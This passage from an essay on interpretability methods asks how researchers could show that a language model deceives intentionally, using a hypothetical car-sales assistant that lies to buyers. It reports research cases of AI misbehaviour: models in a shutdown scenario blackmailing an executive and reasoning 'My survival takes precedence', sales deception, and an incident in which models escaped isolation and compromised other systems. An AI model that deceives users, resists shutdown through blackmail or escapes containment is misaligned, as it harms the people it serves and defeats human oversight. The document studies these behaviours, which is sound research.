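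Once a researcher has found one carrier, she can look for its backups with less computation. Gong and colleagues ablate each candidate twice, once with the known components present and once with them removed, and rank the candidates by how much their effect grows. Ablating an irrelevant head has little effect either time, whereas ablating a dormant backup has an effect only when the known components are removed. They prove that measuring components individually in the intact model can fail to distinguish the two.

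The number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of candidates. In GPT-2 small, the method ranked a known backup above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The evidence is weaker for other groups of heads and prompts. In twelve further tests on these, the researchers compared the ranking with how much each component actually repaired. The agreement was positive in eleven tests but averaged only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match.

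The researcher can also add the prediction where it is missing. Mueller recommends injecting a state as well as ablating it for this reason. In the informed buyer's run, both carriers are at 0 and the gap is −1. Setting either one to 0.8 raises the gap to 2.2, because the output uses the larger value. The researcher can therefore find both carriers without testing combinations. Injection doesn't show which carrier was active in the original run, because injecting into a backup would also raise the gap. She can check that with a probe.

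Mueller also recommends testing on varied inputs. This matters here because a carrier that seems to have no effect with one buyer may have a large effect with another. With the distrustful buyer, both carriers are at −0.8 and the gap is −4.2. Ablating one carrier sets it to 0, which is now the larger of the two values, and the gap rises to −1.

Partial interventions can reveal a backup that complete ablation hides. Ahmad and colleagues point out that the usual forms of ablation change a signal by an amount that varies from prompt to prompt and that the researcher doesn't choose. A researcher could instead lower the first carrier in steps, from 0.8 to 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. Suppose a backup switches on when the first carrier falls below 0.3. The gap would drop from 2.2 to 1.4 and then 0.6, and return to 2.2 for the last two steps. If both carriers were active from the start, the gap would stay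 at 2.2.

The researcher can also remove the prediction repeatedly. She trains a probe, removes its direction, trains another probe on what remains, and continues until new probes do no better than chance. Doing this to the residual stream at every token would remove all the copies at that layer that such probes can detect. But later layers could still recompute the prediction from the fact that this buyer hasn't seen the notes. If she removes that fact too, she changes what the assistant represents about the buyer's present knowledge as well as its prediction. A habit that depends on whether the buyer has seen the paperwork would then change as well, which is the same problem that changing the prompt has.

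Each additional ablation also adds to the damage. Removing enough components eventually stops almost any model from lying, because it can no longer produce a sensible answer. Gong and colleagues controlled for this by comparing the name movers with other groups of heads whose removal did as much harm. They searched 5,000 random groups of three and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, loss of performance and overall change to the output. Removing these groups did not reveal the backups. The researchers also measured how much each joint ablation disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text.

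The researcher should make the same comparison for the sales assistant. If it admits the fault when she ablates six components that carry the predicted belief, she should find other groups of six whose ablation disturbs its ordinary answers as much, and check that it still lies when each group is ablated. She could reduce the damage by patching in the carriers' values from the informed buyer's run instead of ablating them, since the model produces all of those values together when it talks to him.

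## Computation spread across a model

In the examples of redundancy, each carrier held the whole prediction. A network may instead divide a prediction among many components, so that no single state represents what the buyer will believe. A researcher who tests the components one at a time can then miss a real cause, because each has so little effect on the reply. She can also identify a false cause, because a state that carries part of the prediction usually carries other information too, and altering that information may change the reply.

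### Ten small contributions

Suppose ten components each add 0.08 to D, the difference a denial makes to the buyer's belief, so that D has its usual value of 0.8. The gap is gD − h, with g = 4 and h = 1, so it falls by 0.32 for each component the researcher removes.

| Components removed | D | Gap | Chance of a denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 2.2 | 90% |
| 1 | 0.72 | 1.88 | 87% |
| 6 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 57% |
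| 7 | 0.24 | −0.04 | 49% |
| 10 | 0 | −1 | 27% |

Removing any one of the ten components leaves the assistant's preferred reply unchanged. A researcher who recorded only that reply might conclude that the prediction played no part, even though the assistant would usually admit the fault without the prediction. If she recorded the gap, she would find that the ten components contribute equally and together account for its whole fall from 2.2 to −1.

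Counting sampled replies is only slightly better. Removing one component lowers the chance of a denial by about three percentage points, so she would need roughly 1,500 replies with the component and 1,500 without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If she computes the difference from the model's probabilities instead, she needs only one run with the component and one without it.

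A threshold can cause the same error later in the analysis. Mueller points out that researchers often measure continuous effects but then keep only the components whose effects exceed an arbitrary threshold. A threshold of 0.5 would exclude all ten components from the explanation of the lie.

The two measures can diverge just as much in a real model. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) tested GPT-2 small on the sentences about Mary and John. Patching one direction inside a single layer cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average but changed its answer in only 4.2% of cases. They argue that the effect is large for one component, because three like it would reliably change the answer.

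Scores don't always reveal small contributions. Suppose a later layer checks only whether the ten components add up to more than 0.5, and treats the buyer as persuadable if they do. Removing three components leaves a total of 0.56, so the gap stays at 2.2, but removing a fourth lowers the total to 0.48 and the gap to −1. The researcher would then need to ablate components jointly, as she does for full redundancy.

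She may be able to change all ten components at once. Each one adds its output to the residual stream, so if they all write along the same direction at the same token, patching that direction after the last one replaces the entire prediction. If they write at different tokens, attention heads in later layers can still read the contributions she hasn't changed.

### Predictions in the written reasoning

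A model that reasons in writing before it answers can also store a prediction in that text. If it writes "he hasn't seen the notes, so he'll take my word for it", its attention heads can attend to that sentence when the reply begins. Patching the prediction at the last token would leave the sentence in place, so the gap might not change.

The simplest solution is to stop the assistant from reasoning, but that may change the behaviour the researcher wants to explain. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) reports that reasoning can make models less likely to deceive, and that the effect begins before they write the first word of their reasoning.

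She could instead cut the reasoning short. When Shkolnikov let his models reason, about 87% of the texts stated the eventual answer before he measured the models' preference, so he was partly measuring whether a model's preference matched the answer it had already given. He therefore cut each text before the first sentence that committed to an answer. For the sales assistant, she would have to cut the text before the first sentence about what the buyer will believe.

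Deleting that sentence and letting the assistant continue is less reliable, because the assistant may write the same thing again. *Thought Anchors* (2025) tests sentences by resampling, which means having the model generate the text again from a chosen point. It describes some sentences as overdetermined, because the preceding text leads the model back to much the same content. Its measure of a sentence's importance therefore counts only replacements with a different meaning.

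Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, removed an idea from the rest of the text as well. They resampled a sentence repeatedly until its content no longer returned later. In their main scenario, a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Four reasoning models sometimes blackmailed him. Their reasoning sometimes included sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which look like a motive. But these sentences disappeared after one to four rounds of resampling, and removing them barely changed the models' decisions. Removing sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect.

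The researcher could remove "he'll take my word for it" in the same way and compare the gap, averaged over many reasoning texts. If the gap doesn't change, the sentence may have been a rationalisation, or it may have reported a prediction that the assistant still represents internally. Macar and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. Their method works only on text, so their result does not settle whether self-preservation influenced the models. To rule out the possibility that the prediction still has an effect through its internal representation, the researcher has to remove the sentence and patch that representation in the same run.

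Writing a replacement sentence by hand is quicker but can hide an effect. When Macar and colleagues inserted their own sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern, the models often ignored or soon contradicted them, and the rate of blackmail hardly changed. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. An assistant might therefore ignore a handwritten "he won't believe me" but still use the predictions it writes itself.

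A prediction can also influence the reasoning without appearing in it. Macar and colleagues gave a model with 14 billion weights multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". For each of 40 selected questions, they took one reasoning text in which the model reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the same question without the hint, followed by the opening sentences of that text, and let it finish. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they included more sentences, and the rate usually rose gradually rather than jumping at any one sentence.

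The sales assistant might likewise focus its reasoning on the March service and leave out the gearbox because the buyer is easy to persuade. If no sentence mentions his belief, the experimenter has no sentence to delete. Reading the reasoning may not help either. In *Think Before You Lie*, automated raters did no better than chance at predicting deceptive recommendations from the reasoning.

The researcher could also use a transplant here. She would patch the prediction before the reasoning starts, let the assistant write its reasoning, and cut the text before it states an answer. She would then place the text after the original prompt in an unpatched run. If the gap is smaller than with the assistant's ordinary reasoning, the prediction affected the reply through the text, whether or not the text mentions the prediction.

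### One direction, several effects

A model can represent far more properties than its list of numbers has entries, so the directions for different properties can't all be perpendicular. Changing one property therefore slightly changes others.

Let v be the direction for "he will reject a denial" and u the direction for honesty, both of length 1. If the researcher moves the state by α along v, its honesty value, measured along u, changes by α(u · v). With α = 4 and u · v = 0.3, the honesty value rises by 1.2. If each unit of honesty adds 1 to h, the penalty for saying something false, the gap falls by 1.2 even if the assistant never uses its prediction of the buyer's belief.

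Patching can also change topic and tone. If informed buyers in the training examples sound more formal, the probe's direction may overlap with formality, and patching along it may make the assistant write more formally.

The researcher can remove an overlap she has measured. She replaces v with v − (u · v)u, rescales the result to length 1, and patches along that direction, which leaves the honesty value unchanged. She then does the same for topic, tone and the buyer's mood. If the gap still falls, those properties don't explain the effect. If it no longer falls, the result is ambiguous, because the model may have been using the part of the prediction that overlapped with those properties.

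This works only for properties she has thought of. The test that distinguishes a prediction from an honesty switch is to reverse the assistant's goal. It doesn't require a list of properties, because an accidental change in tone or honesty is unlikely to favour lying under one goal and admission under the other.

### Patches that open an unused pathway

A patch can also change the reply through a part of the network that the model wasn't using. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that takes a number x, computes three hidden values and returns x:

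hidden values = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

The first value varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third carries x from the input to the output.

Suppose x is 1 in the base run and 5 in the source run. Patching the third value changes the output to 5, as it should. Patching along a direction that combines the first two values equally also changes the output to 5. The first value differs between the runs by 4 and the second by 0, so the patch adds the average, 2, to each. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The combined direction therefore seems to carry x to the output, although neither of the first two values does so in normal use.

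In the sales assistant, the first value might represent whether the buyer will believe a denial, without affecting anything. The second might make the assistant admit faults when active, but never be active in an ordinary sale. A probe would show that the combined direction tracks the buyer's predicted belief, and patching along it would change "No" to "Yes". Together, these results would wrongly suggest that the assistant says "No" because it predicts the buyer will believe it.

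The patch that cut GPT-2's preference for the right name by 46.7% was of this kind. Makelov and colleagues found its direction with distributed alignment search, which learns which part of a state to swap. They used two checks to compare it with a direction in the residual stream. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of more than 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average after the patch.

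| What they patched | Inside one layer | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction, minus the part that the next step can't read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Inside the layer, most of the effect depended on information that could not reach the rest of the network. Replacing the layer's whole activation made the model slightly more confident in the right name. All three patches had similar effects in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues consider patches to the residual stream less prone to the problem, because everything computed so far at the last token has to pass through it.

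Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that a faithful direction can include a part that has no effect on the next step, because nothing prevents a network from storing information there. In the tiny network, they apply the first check to the third value, which does carry x. Patching only the part of that direction that affects the next step gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the check wrongly rejects the direction.

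This counterexample works only because Wu and colleagues don't stretch the readable part back to length 1. If they did, the patch would give 5 again. But the misleading direction would also give 5 if stretched the same way, because only one direction in this network affects the output. The check therefore can't identify the faithful direction in a network this small, with or without the stretching.

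Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. They take the 4.2% of changed answers as a failure to find any relevant structure and compare it with about 85% in one of their own studies. In their view, a patch that works through an unexpected pathway reveals something real about the network.

That may be true, but the researcher wants to know why the assistant said "No" in a particular run, and a pathway that carried nothing in that run can't have caused the reply. The second check, replacing the whole activation, helps because it doesn't depend on how she divides the direction. If patching the direction changes the reply but replacing the whole activation doesn't, she should suspect an unused pathway. The check can miss an unused pathway if the same layer also contains the real carrier. In the tiny network, for example, replacing all three values gives 5, the same result as the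 misleading patch.

### States the model never produces

Copying part of a state while leaving the rest alone can create a combination that no prompt would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows this with an example. Suppose all natural states of some kind lie within a disc of radius r, with one state at the right-hand edge and another at the top. Combining the first state's horizontal position with the second's vertical position gives a point √2 × r from the centre, about 41% farther out than any natural state of that kind.

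Three common methods, including distributed alignment search and adding the average difference between two groups, produced altered states outside the natural range. Such a state may be harmless if the unusual part has no effect on later computation, but it was not harmless in a small constructed network. For one input, adding the average difference changed the network's decision only by activating a unit that was silent for every natural input. The decision no longer changed once the altered state was moved back into the natural range.

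The researcher can use the same safeguard. She would collect internal states from many real prompts in which the buyer will reject a denial and check whether the patched state falls among them. If it doesn't, she would move it to the nearest point that does. If the gap then returns to 2.2, the original patch probably worked by producing an abnormal state.

The researcher can also discourage abnormal states while learning which directions to swap. Grant and colleagues penalised altered states the further they were from the average natural state with the intended properties. On synthetic data, this reduced a measure of the difference between altered and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007 without lowering accuracy. They warn that a smaller difference reduces the risk of activating an unused pathway but does not remove it. They also constructed a patch that had the expected effect in one context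 and a different effect in another, so the researcher should repeat her patch with other cars, questions and listeners.

Disturbing the model may be enough to make it honest. *Think Before You Lie* reports that disturbances to the input, the output or the internal states easily changed deceptive answers back to honest ones. A patch might therefore take the gap from 2.2 to below 0 just by disturbing the assistant, even if its arithmetic remained perfect. A change in the gap's sign can rule out damage that makes both replies equally likely, but not a disturbance that favours honesty.

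Random changes of the same size would help detect such a disturbance. Making the assistant lie to the informed buyer is a stronger test, because a general tendency to return to honesty couldn't cause that lie.

### When several descriptions fit

Distributed alignment search tests whether a network implements a proposed algorithm, such as "predict what the buyer will believe after each reply, then compare". It usually allows only linear maps between the two, so each variable in the algorithm corresponds to a set of directions in the network's activations.

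Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a limit, and under fairly weak assumptions, a map exists from any network to any algorithm. They also tried more flexible maps on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. With these maps, they correctly predicted the effect of every swap on sentences like the one about Mary and John. A sufficiently flexible map can therefore perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the model.

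She should therefore decide how flexible the map may be before she sees the results, and run the same search on a copy of the assistant with random weights. If the copy matches the algorithm equally well, the match is not evidence that the assistant predicts beliefs. Sutter and colleagues found that simpler maps became sufficient as training progressed, so a match that needs only a simple map is more convincing. But if she allows only linear maps, she will miss a prediction that the assistant encodes in a form they can't capture. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between this risk and the risk of accepting a meaningless match.

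Even with ordinary methods, several explanations can fit the same network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that different sets of components could reproduce a network's behaviour, and that one set could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also match the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of the network's state.

Some ambiguity about where the prediction is doesn't matter for the claim that the assistant misleads because it predicts a false belief. One researcher may describe ten components that each carry a tenth of the prediction, and another may describe a single direction in the residual stream that carries all of it, but both say that the assistant used the prediction.

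The ambiguity matters when a description that doesn't involve predicted beliefs fits equally well. For example, the assistant might have a rule of denying faults to anyone who hasn't seen the inspection notes, which fits both the persuadable and the informed buyer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* discusses testing explanations against several complementary criteria, and one could be a case where the two descriptions predict different results. Suppose the buyer has seen the notes, but they are in German, which he can't read. The gap should be near 2.2 if the assistant predicts beliefs, because it should expect him to accept a denial, and near −1 if it follows the rule.

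## Whether a passed test establishes intention

Suppose the assistant passes every test. The gap rises with D, reverses when the goal is reversed, and stays near 2.2 for the buyer who can't read German. The researcher has altered every copy of the prediction, and neither damage nor an honesty switch explains the results. She can then say that the assistant misleads buyers because it predicts they will believe something false. Whether it also intends to deceive them depends partly on what an intention is, and philosophers disagree about that.

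### The climber who let go

In 1963, the philosopher Donald Davidson pointed out that someone can have a reason for an action and perform it without acting for that reason. For example, a salesman who would gain from a buyer's mistake might deny a fault only because he misread the notes. Davidson argued that the reason for which someone acts must cause the action. The researcher's interventions test for a cause of this kind.

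Davidson later showed that an action isn't intentional just because a desire and a belief caused it. In his example, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to get rid of the weight and the danger, and knows he could do so by loosening his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused what he wanted, but he did not drop the man intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

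Something similar could happen in the assistant. Its goal is for the buyer to think the gearbox is sound, and it predicts that it could bring this about. Suppose the goal and the prediction together disrupt the attention heads that retrieve "faulty" from the inspection notes, so the assistant gives the most common answer to "any problems?", which is "No". The prediction has caused the denial, but the assistant did not choose to deny the fault, just as the climber did not choose to let go.

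The table uses the earlier decision model to compare this assistant with one that acts on its prediction. It assumes that the disruption happens whenever the assistant has the goal of misleading a buyer and predicts that some reply would mislead the buyer.

| Buyer and goal | Gap if it acts on the prediction | Gap if the prediction disrupts it |
|---|---|---|
| Persuadable, mislead him | 2.2 | 2.2 |
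| Informed, mislead him | −1 | −1 |
| Distrustful, mislead him | −4.2 | 2.2 |
| Persuadable, inform him | −4.2 | −1 |

A patch from the informed buyer can't distinguish the two assistants, because they differ only in the last two rows. To mislead the distrustful buyer, the assistant would have to admit the fault. The disrupted assistant still says "No", so it fails to mislead that buyer. The check question about the notes may also reveal the disruption, because the assistant no longer tracks what the notes contain.

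The causal chain might be deviant in one run and normal in the rest, for example if only a very confident prediction causes the disruption. Unlike the climber's fall, a run can be repeated, so the researcher can lower D in small steps in the run she wants to explain. The gap should shrink gradually if the assistant acts on the prediction, but change abruptly if lowering D ends a disruption.

Sensitivity to the prediction and the goal doesn't rule out every deviant route. The dealership might have a separate program that reads the prediction and the goal from the assistant's activations and sends whichever reply serves the goal. The replies would then follow D perfectly, even though the assistant hadn't selected them. The researcher avoids this case by using the model's own probabilities to measure the gap. If a component inside the model did what the separate program does, it would be hard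 to call the route deviant, because deciding is roughly combining a goal with a prediction to select a reply.

Thormann's definition deals with deviant chains by requiring the states to cause the behaviour "in the way that they function to". He means function in the historical sense, so an accidental disruption wouldn't count. But if the disruption happened to close sales, training might have strengthened it and so given it a function. The case of the distrustful buyer would then be a better guide than the training history. Thormann concedes that unintentional human behaviour could meet his definition, which he doesn't offer for agents with genuine beliefs and intentions.

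### What else intentions do

The philosopher Iwan Williams has compared states inside language models with five features of human intentions, drawing on Michael Bratman's work on planning. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) explains these features. The researcher's test covers only some of them.

| Feature | What it means | Does the test cover it? |
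|---|---|---|
| Directive function | The state's function is to make the world match its content | Yes, if "function" means its present role and not its history |
| Abstraction | Different actions could fulfil the same intention | Only if the test includes misleading truths as well as denials |
| Temporal distality | The outcome can be far in the future | Slightly, since the buyers decide tomorrow |
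| Commitment | The intention is stable, fits with others and resists reconsideration | No |
| Planning | The intention is part of a wider set of plans | No |

The easiest remaining property to test is abstraction, which means that the assistant can pursue the same goal in different ways. An assistant that intends the buyer to think the gearbox is sound should be able to say "We serviced that gearbox in March" instead of giving a denial. If it pursues the false belief only by saying "No", its goal may be narrower than the researcher thinks.

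Commitment is harder to establish, because a model passes the test by changing its reply as soon as its prediction changes, whereas a committed liar may keep to his story after he realises that nobody believes it. The researcher could let the assistant deny the fault, patch in the prediction that the buyer will reject any denial, and then have the buyer ask again. If the assistant repeats the denial, it may only be staying consistent with the conversation. In Shkolnikov's guessing game, the models kept to an answer about 99% of the time once it was in the text. So the researcher should also run a version in which she writes the first denial herself. If the assistant keeps to her denial as firmly as to its own, then keeping to its own is no evidence of an earlier commitment.

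Williams looked at the features for planned rhymes and at function vectors, which a model forms from a few examples of a task and which make it carry out that task. According to Friedman and Duede, he found that these states have some but not all of the five features. In *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, an interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, he said that the title question may not have a clean yes or no answer. He thinks it may be more informative to say in which respects a state resembles an intention.

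For deception, the missing features may matter less than they seem to. Someone who blurts out a lie in answer to an unexpected question deceives intentionally without a plan. The "because" clause concerns the intention with which somebody acts, while distality and planning belong mainly to intentions about what to do later. Thormann suggests treating a g-desire as an intention when no stronger g-desire opposes it, and says that such a state would need only two features from Williams's list, directive function and commitment. A positive gap is some evidence that nothing stronger opposed the lie, but it doesn't show that the goal would last. An AI that concealed something from its testers for months would need commitment and probably planning, so a test based on single replies provides little evidence about that danger.

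### Where the goal came from

Shkolnikov argues that even good evidence of a deceptive mechanism does not establish agency, which he defines as behaviour driven by the system's own objective. He imagines a person instructed to read out a misleading script in a particular situation. The listener may be deceived, but the strategy came from whoever wrote the script. The assistant's goal might likewise come from the dealership's prompt or from training.

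A script reader who says the same lines to everyone would fail the researcher's test, because his words don't depend on what he expects the listener to believe. If he replaces lines that won't work on a particular listener with ones that will, he is deceiving the listener himself, even if someone else gave him the job. The same is true of a salesman who lies to earn a commission set by his employer.

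Shkolnikov's definition of deceit requires an intent to mislead the recipient and to achieve an objective, but he says the objective may come from outside the system. His argument about origins therefore counts against calling the assistant an agent in his sense, and leaves open whether it deceived the buyer. Thormann mentions a related view, based on Kant's distinction between mechanisms and organisms, that language models lack intentions because they don't set their own goals, but he doesn't require self-set goals for g-desires.

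It is also unclear what experiment could satisfy Shkolnikov. He points out that training and the input determine a model's scores, so an external source can always explain its objective. One could say much the same about people, whose genes and upbringing shape what they want. Shkolnikov contrasts models with simple organisms such as bacteria and the Venus flytrap, whose environment doesn't fully determine their internal state. He suggests that an artificial system may have to learn by interacting with the physical world to have agency. Agency in this sense has little to do with deception if a flytrap can have it and an assistant that tailors its lies to each buyer may not.

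The origin of a goal still affects what to do about it. If g, the value the assistant places on the false belief, falls to zero when the dealership deletes an instruction, deleting the instruction solves the problem. If g stays at 4, the developer probably has to change the training. Shkolnikov recommends a similar check for harnesses, the software that calls a model repeatedly to keep it working on a task. He applies this to the Hugging Face incident, in which models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolation and compromised other organisations' systems. The prompt supplied the objective and the harness kept the models going, so he takes the incident as strong evidence of capability and of a control risk, but not of malicious agency. Removing a harness can reveal that a goal came from it, but a goal that persists may still have come from training.

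### The model or the character

The intention might belong to a character the model is playing. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare models to an accomplished actor who can play an autocrat or a gangster and improvise in new situations. The character's willingness to betray his friends reveals nothing fundamental about what the actor wants and doesn't predict what he will do offstage. They also doubt that a model can "pretend" to be something else, since it may have no single identity of its own.

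Unlike an actor on a stage, an actor who telephones a real customer, stays in character and takes the customer's money has deceived that customer. So the researcher needs to find out whose belief the model's prediction is about.

The trading system Alpha has two possible listeners, the fictional manager Amy and the person who wrote the prompt. A model could predict that Amy will believe the report while also representing that the prompt's writer knows the truth. The researcher should look for both predictions and alter them separately. If only the prediction about Amy affects the reply, the model is working out how a deceptive character would behave. If the prediction about the prompt's writer also affects the reply, the behaviour can't be dismissed as role-play.

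Some evidence suggests that models recognise such scenarios as artificial. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro what job the writer of a prompt most probably had, it often guessed AI safety researcher for prompts from the honesty benchmark MASK, but rarely for prompts from real applications. When they told models to stop role-playing partway through a MASK scenario, the models almost always returned to their usual identity. Smith and colleagues caution that asking about realism may itself draw a model's attention to it, so a model that calls a scenario artificial when asked may not have been representing it as fiction while writing its reply.

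The used-car assistant is a simpler case. The buyer is a real customer, and nothing in the conversation tells him that the assistant is performing. Even if "the assistant" is a character, the prediction about the buyer is in the network, and the network uses it to produce the words he reads. But the same model might report the fault when playing a mechanic, so a passed test with the dealership's prompt supports a claim only about the model in that role. The researcher would need to repeat the test in other roles before attributing a general intention to the model.

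### What explains the whole pattern

The argument so far rests on the assumption that intentions are states inside a system, which interpretationists reject. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) defines interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Smith and colleagues adopt a version from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by attributing that belief to it. Thormann cites Goldstein and Lederman (2025) for a similar argument about language models.

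On this view, a failed test doesn't rule out intention. A chess program that searches through possible moves may often play discovered attacks, where moving one piece opens an attack by another. Expecting these attacks can help an opponent, even though the program may have no internal state that stands for "discovered attack". An assistant might likewise behave as if it intends to fool buyers without having any internal state that represents a prediction of their beliefs. Smith and colleagues don't think language models work much like the chess program, but they use the example to show that a regular pattern of behaviour need not have one internal cause.

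A passed test doesn't establish intention either. Suppose the assistant passes in English but reports the fault to the same persuadable buyers whenever they ask in Spanish. An intention to keep buyers ignorant would not explain this behaviour well. As Thormann notes, Goldstein and Lederman acknowledge that models show instabilities that are hard to reconcile with beliefs and desires.

Smith and colleagues also point out that several combinations of beliefs and goals can explain the same reply from a language model. We can often guess what an animal believes from what it does, because we know it wants food and safety, but with a language model we are unsure of both its beliefs and its goals. The assistant may say "No" because it wants the buyer to be fooled, or because it wants to please him and predicts that he hopes for good news.

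Representationalists answer that the researcher can look inside the model, because they hold that a belief or desire is an internal representation with a particular role, such as tracking the truth or guiding action. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) examines both internal representations and dispositions to act. The researcher has evidence of both, since she has found a state that carries the prediction and shown how the reply depends on it. She can also alter the predictions "he will be pleased" and "he will think the gearbox is sound" separately, which distinguishes two explanations that fit the same behaviour. According to Friedman and Duede, Goldstein and Levinstein think internal evidence is especially valuable for language models because we have much less behavioural evidence about them than about people, but perfect access to their internal states.

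Friedman and Duede think researchers should study behaviour across many contexts first. One reason they give is that a probe can't distinguish belief from acceptance, where acceptance means treating something as true for practical purposes without necessarily believing it. A belief should respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas an acceptance can change with the stakes. A researcher could test the assistant for this by raising the penalty for a denial that the buyer rejects, while keeping the evidence about whether he will reject it the same. If the assistant then predicts a different belief in the buyer, its prediction looks more like an acceptance.

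The distinction between believing something and assuming it for a purpose may not matter much for deception. A poker player who bluffs on the assumption that his opponent will fold is trying to deceive him, even if he privately doubts it will work. The distinction matters more for the assistant's representation of the gearbox. If the assistant treats the gearbox as faulty for one purpose and sound for another, it is unclear whether it tried to make the buyer believe something that it represented as false.

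The two views differ less over a passed test than over a failed one. Thormann describes a computational form of interpretationism, due to David Chalmers, in which a system's internal states and mechanisms are among the facts the attribution has to explain. On that version, the researcher's results support the attribution but don't settle it. Smith and colleagues say that an explicit representation would perhaps be enough for a belief but isn't necessary. The two camps would still disagree about the Spanish conversations, because a representationalist could say that the assistant has an intention that operates only in English, whereas an interpretationist might deny that it has one at all.

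### Assessing harm without intent

Tarsney's definition avoids these disputes because it depends only on whether a statement tends to move the listener away from what she would believe with full information and time to think. In a passage that Thormann quotes, Tarsney argues that a system able to persuade people to buy a harmful product "poses a danger regardless of what's going on inside its head".

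To apply this at the dealership, the researcher could ask one group what they think of the gearbox after talking to the assistant, and compare their answers with those of a similar group who had read the inspection notes at leisure. She would not need probes, patches or a theory of intention. The method would also detect cases where the assistant misleads people with true statements or out of trained habit.

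She would lose the connection to why the assistant gave its reply. An honest mistake about the gearbox counts as deceptive on this definition. So does an honest admission to the distrustful buyer, because it tends to convince him that the gearbox is sound. A deliberate lie to the informed buyer doesn't count, because he has read the notes and the lie doesn't change his belief. As Thormann points out, Tarsney was defining deceptive statements, not strategic deception, so these results aren't errors in his account. Thormann agrees with Tarsney about the danger but argues that his own category identifies dangerous systems with fewer false alarms.

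Even researchers who have done the internal experiments should describe them carefully. Summerfield and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute, compare research on scheming, in which AI systems covertly pursue goals their developers didn't intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers read sentences into the signs of chimpanzees such as Nim, until one of them, Herbert Terrace, reviewed the recordings and found that trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim. Summerfield and colleagues see a similar risk in saying that models "know" they are being tested when an experiment shows only that they can tell transcripts of tests from other conversations. An image classifier can likewise distinguish indoor scenes from outdoor ones without knowing whether it is indoors itself.

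They accept that a functional reading of mental terms may be reasonable, and that some of these terms are hard to avoid. For "deception", they want evidence that a system misleads someone while maintaining an accurate representation of the facts. The researcher has that evidence if the assistant still represents the gearbox as faulty when it says "No". She also has evidence about the cause of the reply, which their condition doesn't require, so she can report that the assistant used a prediction of the buyer's false belief to choose a reply that served its goal. If she calls this an intention to deceive, she should say which account of intention she is using. Calling the assistant malicious would need evidence about its attitude to the buyer's loss, which none of her interventions altered.
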